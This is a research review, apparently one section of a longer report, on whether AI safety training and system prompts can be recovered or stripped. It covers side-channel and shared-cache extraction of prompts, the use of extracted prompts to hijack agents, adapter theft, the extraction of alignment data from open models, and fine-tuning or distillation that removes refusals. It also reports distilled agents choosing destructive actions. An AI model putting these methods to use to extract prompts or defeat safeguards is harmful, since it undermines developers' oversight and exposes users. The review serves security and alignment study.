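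The team also estimated the hidden vector *h* from the emissions. Llama's *W* is public, so multiplying it by the estimated *h* gives a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For words in the training recordings, the right token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For words not in those recordings, it ranked in the top 100 in 67% of cases but almost never in the top five.

The hidden vector depends on everything the model has read, so it also contains information about the prompt. Another model, trained to reconstruct prompts from *h*, produced prompts that included the right keyword in 88.7% of cases. But every test prompt asked the model to say hello followed by one keyword, so there was little else to recover. The result therefore does not show that a full system prompt could be recovered. The team also fixed the processor's speed and used a laboratory signal to line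 up the recordings, and a real attacker would have to find substitutes for both.

In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing system prompt recovery by trying to recover rules given to a model. They studied hybrid models, which compress part of the conversation into a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size block of numbers. Each test conversation included private facts about an invented person and rules for answering certain commands.

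The researchers looked at 8,192 of the numbers, less than 0.2% of the state. For a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, they picked the right one of four rules 35% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For an even smaller model from IBM's Granite family, they were right every time when the readings contained no noise. They could still read some information about Qwen's rules after 24 more turns of conversation on public topics.

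These results required direct access to part of the state, which an outsider might get if a service stored or moved it carelessly. The team's power measurements recovered less. On a test board that performed a single step of the model's computation, power readings revealed private facts, each from a choice of four. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, the team used an ordinary account on the host machine to estimate people's ages from the chip's power use, with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the same typical age. The team did not try to recover the rules in either power experiment, and picking one rule from four known options is much easier than reading an unknown prompt.

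### Shared prompt caches

Prompt caching is the most direct threat to system prompts, because the same prompt opens every request to a product. Requests that begin with stored text get faster answers, and *Mirage* cites earlier attacks that used this timing difference to recover system instructions through repeated guesses. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the service is.

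The attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers began separating caches by account or organisation after an earlier audit exposed the problem. In late 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly.

Sharing reappeared when requests went through OpenRouter, which by default sends many customers' requests to a provider under its own account. On Groq, every test request from one customer found text that another had stored, compared with only 4.8% on OpenAI. Timing also revealed sharing on Fireworks. The leak disappeared when customers had OpenRouter use their own provider accounts. Fahey names the theft of system prompts as a risk but used random letters in the tests and didn't try to recover a prompt.

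Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *KeyPooling* that OpenRouter accounts shared a cache for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the traffic. They also had a clearer signal than timing, because many services charge less for cached tokens and tell customers how many there were.

Someone who already has a copy of a prompt can use this signal to check whether anyone sharing the cache is using that prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that a match could show that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine, which asking the model can't do reliably. But a match doesn't reveal which customer the prompt belongs to.

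Recovering unknown text is much harder. In one test, the attacker knew a long passage and had to identify the eight secret words that followed it, given four options for each. There were 65,536 possible sequences, but the attacker could use the signal to check one word at a time, so 32 comparisons were enough. The attacker got all eight words right, using 258 requests including controls.

With 2,048 options for each word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests to recover eight words, and a real system prompt can be thousands of tokens long. Some services also report cached text only in blocks of 128 tokens, which hides most single-word matches. Two other live tests, with eight options per word, had to stop when a cache reading failed.

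These studies needed only an account, not code running on the provider's machines. They mainly concern small companies that build products through gateways, which a lab's own chatbot has no reason to use. One fix is to share only the public opening of a prompt and separate everything after it, which Sun and colleagues estimate would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

### What a system prompt is worth

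Some developers publish their system prompts, including xAI for Grok and, since 2024, Anthropic for its Claude apps. Anyone can also read the prompts in Gemini CLI and Codex CLI because the source code is public. A prompt may be worth more to a small company if its product is mostly a well-written prompt on top of a rented model, because a competitor can rent the same model and copy the prompt.

A system prompt contains some alignment-relevant information. Under the Claude Code prompts that Zheng and colleagues extracted, one subagent may read files but not change them, and another must never overwrite a project's main copy by force. The main agent may help with authorised security testing but not with attacks that knock services offline. A reader learns which tools the agent has and what Anthropic allowed and prohibited in that product.

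The safety training is in the weights, so copying the system prompt doesn't copy the training. How well another model followed the same prompt would depend on its own training. The original model also keeps its training when the prompt is removed. Businesses that use a model through an API routinely supply their own system prompts, and the model's trained refusals remain.

The argument for keeping system prompts secret is that their rules help attackers decide what to try. Zheng and colleagues call prompt extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack. For instance, if a prompt allows more detailed answers for teaching purposes, an attacker who has read it knows to pose as a teacher. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't measure how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker has the prompt.

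Li and colleagues tested how much an extracted system prompt helps an attacker make a chatbot abandon its task and print a set phrase. The attack worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and between 41% and 77% of the time with one, depending on the extraction method.

Much of that gain may be unrelated to the prompt's contents, because the researchers also changed the attack's wording when they added the extracted text. Even output2prompt, which had recovered almost none of the key terms, tripled the success rate. The test also involved a harmless phrase, so it provides little evidence about whether a leaked prompt helps anyone obtain dangerous information that the model has learned to withhold.

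The risk is clearer for agents, where an attacker who knows a tool's exact name can try to trigger it. Extracted prompts generally helped Li and colleagues hijack the six agents, although the success rate fell on BrowserUse.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that current technology can't keep system prompts secret. Developers would therefore be wise to assume that users will read the prompts, leave out passwords and other secrets, and use ordinary software outside the model to enforce important limits, such as which files an agent can open.

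## Can the safety training itself be recovered?

Researchers have recovered a good deal of training data from open-weight models, but very little about how developers made any closed model safe. An attacker could look for the safety training in the weights it changed and in the examples and written principles the developer used to change them.

### The adapter argument

Reading every weight of a large model from physical signals is far out of reach, but *Kraken* argues that an attacker may not need them all. Many companies can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they download an open-weight base model and adjust it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. An attacker who downloads the same base model only has to steal the adapter.

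For each weight matrix *W* that the developer wants to adjust, the tuned model uses

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *α*/*r* is a fixed scaling factor. Together, *A* and *B* contain *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers, far fewer than the *dk* in *W* because the *rank* *r* is usually small. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, *A* and *B* contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*.

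This is still a lot for a physical attack. Adapters of this size on two matrices in each of 32 layers would have about 4.2 million numbers, over 400 times as many as *BarraCUDA* recovered from a real chip. *Kraken* estimates that finding a single 16-bit weight in a language model takes up to 2<sup>44</sup> guesses, or about 18 trillion, because the chip adds several products together before it stores the result. The researchers consider this feasible for a well-resourced attacker, given how few weights an adapter has. But the estimate assumes the attacker can hold the rest of the sum constant, which the researchers concede may not be practical with a language model's inputs. The one weight they identified from a metre away belonged to the public version of Llama, and they didn't attack an adapter.

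The argument assumes that the base model is public, that the adapter stays separate from it, and that the attacker can take measurements near the chip. Even when a developer uses LoRA, the adapter may not stay separate, because the developer can calculate *W*′ in advance and install only the result. The chip then never handles *A* or *B* on its own, so the attacker must again recover full-size matrices.

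An adapter can be easy to copy for someone who sees its effects directly. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines companies that train an adapter on a customer's private data. Existing protocols hide the adapter but show the customer some intermediate results. The experiments used RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Using the model's internal representations of 32 examples, the customer could train a copy that agreed with the company's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. A copy trained on logits alone agreed on about 94%.

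The second number is less impressive because, on three of the four tasks, a customer who ignored the intermediate results and trained a model on their own examples reached up to 92.2% agreement. The difference was large only on the hardest task, where the copies reached 83% to 93% and models trained without the intermediate results reached at most 72%. *StolenLoRA* (2025) reports a similar attack on adapters for public image-recognition models, using a limited number of queries and computer-generated pictures. Both studies copied the behaviour of adapters that sort text or images, and neither copied an adapter that teaches a model to refuse.

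### Where the argument applies

*Kraken*'s argument fits edge products best. According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 is the base for Gemini Nano 4, the next version of the model built into Android phones. Gemini Nano is already available on more than 140 million devices, so an attacker can easily get both the base model and the hardware. The adapter is the doubtful part of the argument, because optimising a model for phones can change all of its weights.

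A successful thief would also learn little about safety training, since anyone can already download Gemma 4 with whatever safety training Google gave it. The thief would learn only about later adjustments, which might matter commercially if, for example, a company had taught the model a specialised task.

For frontier models, the argument fails at the first step because the base models are secret. *Kraken* itself says that an attacker who targets a proprietary model must recover all the weights. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes how the company trained and tested them, says that "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" followed pre-training, which doesn't sound like a small adapter on an otherwise unchanged model.

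The one public hint of adapters on a frontier model comes from *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It quotes the original system card as listing "parameter-efficient fine-tuning", of which LoRA is the best-known method, among the ways Fable 5 might give less effective help with building advanced AI. Anthropic later modified this safeguard, which covered one narrow subject and wasn't how the model learned to refuse.

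A developer could probably put some safety training in an adapter. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe responses. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 40% to 8%, while the model's maths score fell from 71.2 to 70.2. When the team retrained all the weights on the same data, jailbreaks almost never worked, but the maths score dropped to 60.4. The adapter's changes barely overlapped with the directions that mattered most in the original weights, and the team describes it as a "plug-and-play" safety patch. But the Qwen model had already learned to refuse many requests, so the patch contained only the extra training.

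*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that an adapter of rank 1 could teach reasoning models to refuse harmful questions. It also found that retraining the whole model on refusals produced changes with a *stable rank* of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank measures how many independent directions a change effectively uses. So although a small change can be enough to teach refusals, an attacker wouldn't find one in a model that was retrained in full.

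Some of the safety training may also happen before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values between pre-training and that fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. An attacker who recovered only the changes from fine-tuning would miss the reason for the difference.

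### How much of alignment fits in the final layer

Researchers have extracted only the final layer of a commercial language model through queries, so it matters how much of a model's alignment that layer could contain. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* using Llama 2, which Meta released as both a base model and an aligned chat model.

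Chen and colleagues kept the base model's earlier layers fixed and trained only an addition to its final layer, so that its predictions would match the chat model's as closely as possible. Since the earlier processing stayed the same, any improvement had to come from choosing different words. They call what the addition captures *superficial knowledge*.

| Llama 2 model and test | Base model | Base with new final layer | Chat model |
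|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B: maths problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B: truthful, informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B: harmful answers | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 13B: maths problems solved | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 13B: truthful, informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new final layer eliminated harmful answers on one test and toxic answers on another. On average, it also recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the new layer reproduced the chat model's opening tokens almost perfectly.

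Changing the base model's final layer failed to reproduce much of the chat model's reasoning ability. In one maths problem, the altered base model worked step by step, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves a model's ability to reason and use context, and that changing the final layer can't produce this improvement.

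The set of harmful questions used for testing also supplied 421 of the training questions, so the perfect safety score is weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar requests. Refusing a blunt request is also easier than judging whether a chemistry question is innocent or noticing that a long task has become harmful. Those harder tasks presumably require more than a different choice of opening words.

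The result also doesn't mean that extracting a commercial model's final layer captures its refusals. Chen and colleagues built a new final layer and made it produce the refusals on its own. In a model trained in the ordinary way, the earlier layers contribute much of that behavior. The method also required the base model and the aligned model's logits, and outsiders don't have the base model behind a closed product.

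The researchers see defensive uses for this. They made a second version that uses only the logits, so it can transfer between models of different sizes. A patch learned from the 7B model reduced the 13B base model's harmful answers from 80% to 0%. In another test, further training had raised the 7B chat model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%, and the patch lowered it to 8% with little effect on general knowledge.

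### Recovering the training data

An attacker might instead want the examples used in training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that open-weight models often reproduce their training examples. Its "alignment data" includes examples that teach maths, reasoning and instruction-following as well as safety.

The leak comes from the format of the training data. Post-training formats conversations with a *chat template*, which uses special markers to show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Developers typically introduce these markers only in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. Anyone running an open-weight model controls the template and can supply the markers without a question. The model then generates a question and an answer, which are often very close to a training example.

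It is odd that models repeat the *questions*, because this kind of training normally adjusts the weights only to make the answers more likely. Barbero and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. Training on a question *Q* with answer *A* moves the weights in the direction that most increases the probability of *A* given *Q*. The same step also makes *Q* more likely if

∇log *P*(*A*|*Q*) · ∇log *P*(*Q*) > 0

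Each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The product is positive when the two directions partly align, so learning to answer a question can also make the model more likely to write that question. The team offers this as speculation.

Models can also memorise training data during reinforcement learning, though this seems even less likely because the training rewards a model's own attempts. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on public maths problems, reproduced some of them word for word. The probability of it generating some training questions rose from about 10<sup>−11</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> during the training.

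Measured leakage depends on what counts as a match. The usual method counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. A score above 0.9 counts as memorised. The team instead used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, and set the threshold at 0.95 after looking at examples by hand. One generated maths problem had the same question and solution as a training example but different incorrect answer choices. It scored 0.986 for meaning but only 0.699 by the edit-based method.

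The main tests used OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data. When the team generated 100,000 texts with the 13-billion-parameter version, almost none passed the spelling test. The team conservatively estimates that this test undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold.

Part of the increase comes from the looser definition. A problem with the same structure and slightly different numbers can count as a match. That makes sense for someone who wants useful training data, but it doesn't show that the model stored the original. When OLMo 2 wrote texts without the user marker, their best matches among its 939,000 fine-tuning examples had an average score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 when the marker was used. When almost any text scores fairly high, the number of matches depends heavily on the exact threshold.

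The recovered data was nevertheless good enough to train on. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one fine-tuned on the real data. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on school maths (78.5% against 73.8%), somewhat lower on harder maths (17.1% against 20.8%) and much lower on following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, training on 57,000 extracted problems worked about as well as training on the originals, as measured by four maths tests.

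None of these benchmarks tested safety, so the experiments don't show whether extracted data would teach a model to refuse. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if the training data contained many similar ones, so a rare example that settles a borderline case is probably among the hardest to recover. Such an example may also be the most informative about a developer's judgement.

### What is known about closed models

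Barbero and colleagues studied only open models because they needed published training data to check their matches and control of the chat template to run their method. Companies control the template on their own services, so a customer would have to make ordinary text work like the template's special markers. The team thinks this is harder but not necessarily impossible, and leaves it to future work.

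The best-known leak from a closed model began when Richard Weiss, while looking for Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt, came across a 14,000-token text about the model's values (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). Weiss regenerated the answer ten times and found only one small difference. The text wasn't in the system prompt, and it appeared to come from training.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real, that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, and that most of the extracted versions were "pretty faithful" to the original. Consistency alone would not have established this. A customer can therefore sometimes recover alignment-relevant text from the weights of a closed frontier model by asking for it. The recovered text stated principles but did not include the examples or scoring rules that Anthropic used to teach them.

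The leak lost most of its value in January 2026, when Anthropic published the full document, now called Claude's constitution, and let anyone reuse it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that it has over 35,000 tokens. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, say that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". Anyone can therefore read what Anthropic's safety training aims for, but the document doesn't contain the data and methods needed to repeat the training.

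### What recovered safety training is good for

A rival developer could use extracted examples to imitate the training. Good examples are expensive to write, and Barbero and colleagues' retraining results suggest that extracted ones can replace some of that work. Imitation would hurt the company that paid for the data, but the likely result is another model with better safety behaviour. Researchers could also use the extracted examples to check whether a developer trained its model as it described. Someone building an unaligned copy has no reason to imitate safety training.

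An attacker who knew what the training examples looked like could also make a better guess at where the training leaves gaps. If the examples covered English requests about well-known poisons, the attacker might try other languages or less familiar substances. Some evidence suggests that narrow training does leave gaps. In 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on situations close to a test of harmful behaviour reduced the behaviour on that test but not on separate audits.

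But a model can behave well in situations its training data doesn't cover. The same research found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs improved Claude's behaviour in situations that were nothing like those in the texts. An attacker who saw only those texts would have trouble predicting which requests Claude refuses. Asking Claude would be more reliable, and a customer can do that without the training data. The data would mainly save the attacker time by suggesting where to look first, but none of the studies described here measured how much.

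The last possibility is to subtract the safety training, which would be simple arithmetic if an attacker knew exactly how it had changed each weight. However, this requires the aligned model's weights, and an attacker who has those can remove much of the safety behaviour with further training, without knowing how the developer created it. Further training took Chen and colleagues' chat model from 0% to 96% harmful answers. Subtraction is even less useful if the product is an adapter on a public base model, because it only recovers the base model, which anyone can download.

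Subtracting all of post-training would also remove skills the attacker wants. The Llama 2 7B chat model solved 23% of the maths problems, while its base model solved under 4%. The attacker would need to separate the refusals from the useful skills, but the weight changes aren't labelled by what they affect. A "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, mentioned in Anthropic's system card, would suit an attacker much better. It lacks the harmlessness safeguards, and testers use it to measure dangerous abilities, though even this version sometimes considered refusing biology tasks. A thief who could reach the lab's weights would have more reason to look for this model than for the safety data.

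Recovered safety training is therefore more useful to rivals and researchers than to someone who wants an unaligned copy. This could change if developers start building models from separable parts. Anthropic published research in 2026 on confining dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, to modules that a developer can switch on or off. Knowing what each module does could be very useful to someone who had stolen such a model with all its modules. But the thief would need the weights first, and could probably find the modules by experimenting with those weights.

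A better objection is that most attackers don't have the weights. A remote customer can't retrain a closed model, so information about its training might be the only inside help they can get. They also don't need a copy to do harm if they can find one gap in the safety training that lets them get a dangerous answer from the original. Labs therefore have good reason to protect detailed records of what their safety training covers, especially lists of known failures. But the developer can still monitor and correct the original model, and misusing it doesn't bring the customer closer to having an unaligned model of their own.

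The objection is stronger if alignment data is defined as broadly as Barbero and colleagues define it, to include examples that teach maths and reasoning. Those examples are expensive and useful to anyone building a capable model. Someone who wanted an unaligned copy could train an open base model on them and leave out the examples that teach refusal.

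## Does a copy trained on a model's answers keep its safety behaviour?

A copy usually keeps only the safety behaviour shown in the answers it was trained on, and answers collected to copy a skill show very little. The finished model's safety then depends mainly on which model the developer started with and what the developer added later.

### Why skill passes on more easily than refusals

Distillation trains a student model to answer as its teacher does. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, write the goal as finding the student weights *φ* that give the smallest total error over the collected questions and answers:

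*φ*\* = argmin Σ *L*(*g*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a question, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the teacher's answer, *g*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the student's answer, and *L* measures the difference between the two answers. Suppose every question is a harmless programming question. Then a student that would refuse to help a poisoner can have the same total error as one that would agree, so the training doesn't favour the safer student.

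Refusals are rare in data collected to copy a model's programming skill, because programming questions seldom trigger them. Most refusals also use a few stock phrases, so an attacker can find and delete them before training.

The effect on safety depends on whether the student (the model being trained) has already had safety training. A base model has no safety training to lose, and it gains almost no safety behaviour from the answers. A safety-trained model already refuses many requests, and further training may make it refuse fewer. Most of the experiments described below used safety-trained students, but a rival lab would normally start from its own base model.

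A teacher's refusals also limit what a copy can learn. If the teacher won't explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the copy has no explanation to train on. It would have to get those details from its own earlier training, or work them out with the general skills it had learned.

### The medical experiment

Jahan and Sun asked Meditron-7B, a medical language model, 48,000 questions from public medical datasets. They used 25,000 of the answers to train an adapter for Llama 3 8B, which took 16 hours on one GPU and cost about $12. They then tested Meditron, the copy and the untuned Llama model on 50 hand-written harmful prompts and 5,000 more that another model generated by rewording harmful examples. An automatic classifier judged which replies were unsafe.

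| Model | Substantive answers, 50 prompts | Unsafe replies, 50 prompts | Unsafe replies, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 78% | 46% | 48% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% | 65% |

The copy was the least safe of the three on both sets. This supports the claim that the training made Llama 3 less safe, but not Jahan and Sun's stronger conclusion that skill transfers while safety collapses.

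Meditron had little safety behaviour to pass on, since two-thirds of its replies to the hand-written prompts were unsafe. The classifier rated the copy's reply the same as Meditron's on 40 of the 50 prompts, and the same as untuned Llama's on only 28. Part of the change could therefore come from the copy learning Meditron's unsafe behaviour.

The two measures are also hard to reconcile. Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the prompts, yet the classifier labelled 66% of its replies unsafe. At least half of its replies must therefore have counted as both refusals and unsafe. The hand-written set is also small, and on the larger set the copy's lead over untuned Llama falls from 40 percentage points to about 18.

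It isn't clear that the copy acquired Meditron's skill either. On harmless medical questions, the copy's answers scored 0.416 for similarity to Meditron's on one standard measure, while untuned Llama's scored 0.495. On a second measure, the copy scored slightly higher than untuned Llama, at 0.348 against 0.320. The paper's discussion gives the copy's similarity to Meditron as 0.5411, but the results list that number as the copy's similarity to untuned Llama.

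The most important omission in Jahan and Sun's experiment is a control in which Llama is trained on the same questions with answers from another source. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of copying Meditron from the effect of fine-tuning on any medical text.

### Harmless training without a teacher

Other researchers have shown that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals even when the goal isn't to copy another model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) removed anything related to safety from two public sets of everyday questions and answers, then trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on them. After training, both models complied with substantially more of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test.

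They also had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. This version was much less harmful than the one trained on the datasets' answers, but slightly less safe than the model was before fine-tuning. Most of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from training on answers unlike the model's own, rather than from fine-tuning itself. A teacher's answers also differ from those its student would write, so distillation should cause a similar loss.

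Safety scores also vary between training runs. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, one model complied with 73% of the unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. Jahan and Sun also repeated their training, but give figures only for how similar the answers were.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, come closest to the missing control. They trained three small safety-trained models on about 15,000 harmless questions. One version of each learned only from the dataset's reference answers. The other learned from the same answers and from the next-token probabilities of a larger model in the same family. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful requests, when the training used the model's usual chat format:

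| Student and test | Before training | Reference answers only | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

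Every student became less safe when fine-tuned without a teacher. Adding a teacher reduced safety further in three rows, most of all for Llama on HarmBench, and made almost no difference in the others. Much of the lost safety in experiments like the medical one is therefore probably an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

The format of the training text also mattered. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points with the chat format, but by only 3 when Budathoki and colleagues removed the chat template's special markers. They attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their results don't clearly support this. The large rise appeared only when the student and the teacher both used the chat format, and compliance rose by about 2 points when only the student used it.

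One explanation for this fragility is that safety training is shallow. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which fits Chen and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2's base and chat models. Thousands of examples of the assistant helping straight away could easily overwrite a habit of opening with an apology. The 2026 paper also reports that a model can lose safety behaviour even by training repeatedly on its own harmless outputs. Fraser and colleagues saw only slight damage from training on a model's own answers, but they generated those answers once rather than over many rounds.

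### Training on refusals

Adding refusals to the training data should solve the problem if their absence is the only cause. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini, mostly refusals, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, and trained three safety-trained open models on those replies.

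All three students became easier to jailbreak on a separate test. The success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, though the change for Llama could be due to chance. The teacher's rate was 3.1%. The students also got worse at school maths.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to o1-mini's "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject but avoid the harmful part. An AI judge classed 33% of the replies as boundary cases and 57% as simple refusals. A small student may learn from the boundary cases to discuss the subject without learning to leave out the harmful part. When the researchers removed these cases, two of the three students became safer than they had been before training.

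Refusals can pass from one model to another when a developer designs the training for it. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers made a teacher refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, and trained students that learned its safety behaviour without its excessive caution. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training a DeepSeek model on safety data from a Qwen model raised its safety score by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning. The students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment already resisted most jailbreaks, so they had more resistance to lose, which may explain why they became less safe.

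Distillation can also affect different safety behaviours in different ways, which a single refusal score would not show. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But in one test where an attacker tried to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models.

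### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model seems to learn something that its teacher's answers don't visibly contain, unlike the students described so far. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cat.

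If safety behaviour transferred in the same way, a copy trained only on a teacher's programming answers might inherit the teacher's values. Whether it does depends on how closely related the two models are.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which is based on a shared starting point. A simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that gave the teacher its love of cats. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jδ*, where *J* is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. If the training penalises squared differences, its first step moves the student's weights by *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this movement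 and *δ* is

*δ* · (*ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the part that concerns cats. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because a change that makes one network like cats may not have that effect in another.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters by training small base models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how often a student favoured that animal more than every control student did, and by how much its preference had grown in those cases:

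| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So the effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is then rare and small. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found only weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this much as Cloud and colleagues do, by proposing that the signal relies on directions inside the network that are specific to one model.

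Even between identical models, the effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they retrained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and in 0.9% with the standard Qwen prompt.

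Feng and colleagues dispute the title's claim that the effect is an artefact of adapters. In their tests with 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. But with far more data, full retraining also passed on the preference. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full retraining in a much smaller model.

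Distillation normally uses ordinary prose, which can carry more than numbers can. Feng and colleagues also studied phantom transfer, in which a student can pick up a teacher's preference from its answers to everyday requests, even when a filter has removed every reference to that preference and the student comes from another model family. However, later work found that people and AI judges could often spot subtle traces of the preference in the text. Most of what passes between unrelated models therefore seems to be visible in the answers, if only faintly.

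A rival with its own base model will therefore probably inherit little of a teacher's safety training through unrelated data. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals and similar preferences, and none of these experiments shows that a general habit of refusing harmful requests passes on this way. Hidden traits, good or bad, are more likely to carry over when a lab distils its own large model into a smaller one built on the same base.

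In laboratory experiments, copies have picked up unsafe behaviour from the original model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that student models trained on an unsafe agent's outputs became more likely to choose destructive actions in ambiguous situations, even though researchers had cleaned the training data. The students still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. The experiments covered Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

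### Tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes a stronger claim about real copies. It accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are unlikely to retain those of the original. The post includes no safety tests of the three companies' models.

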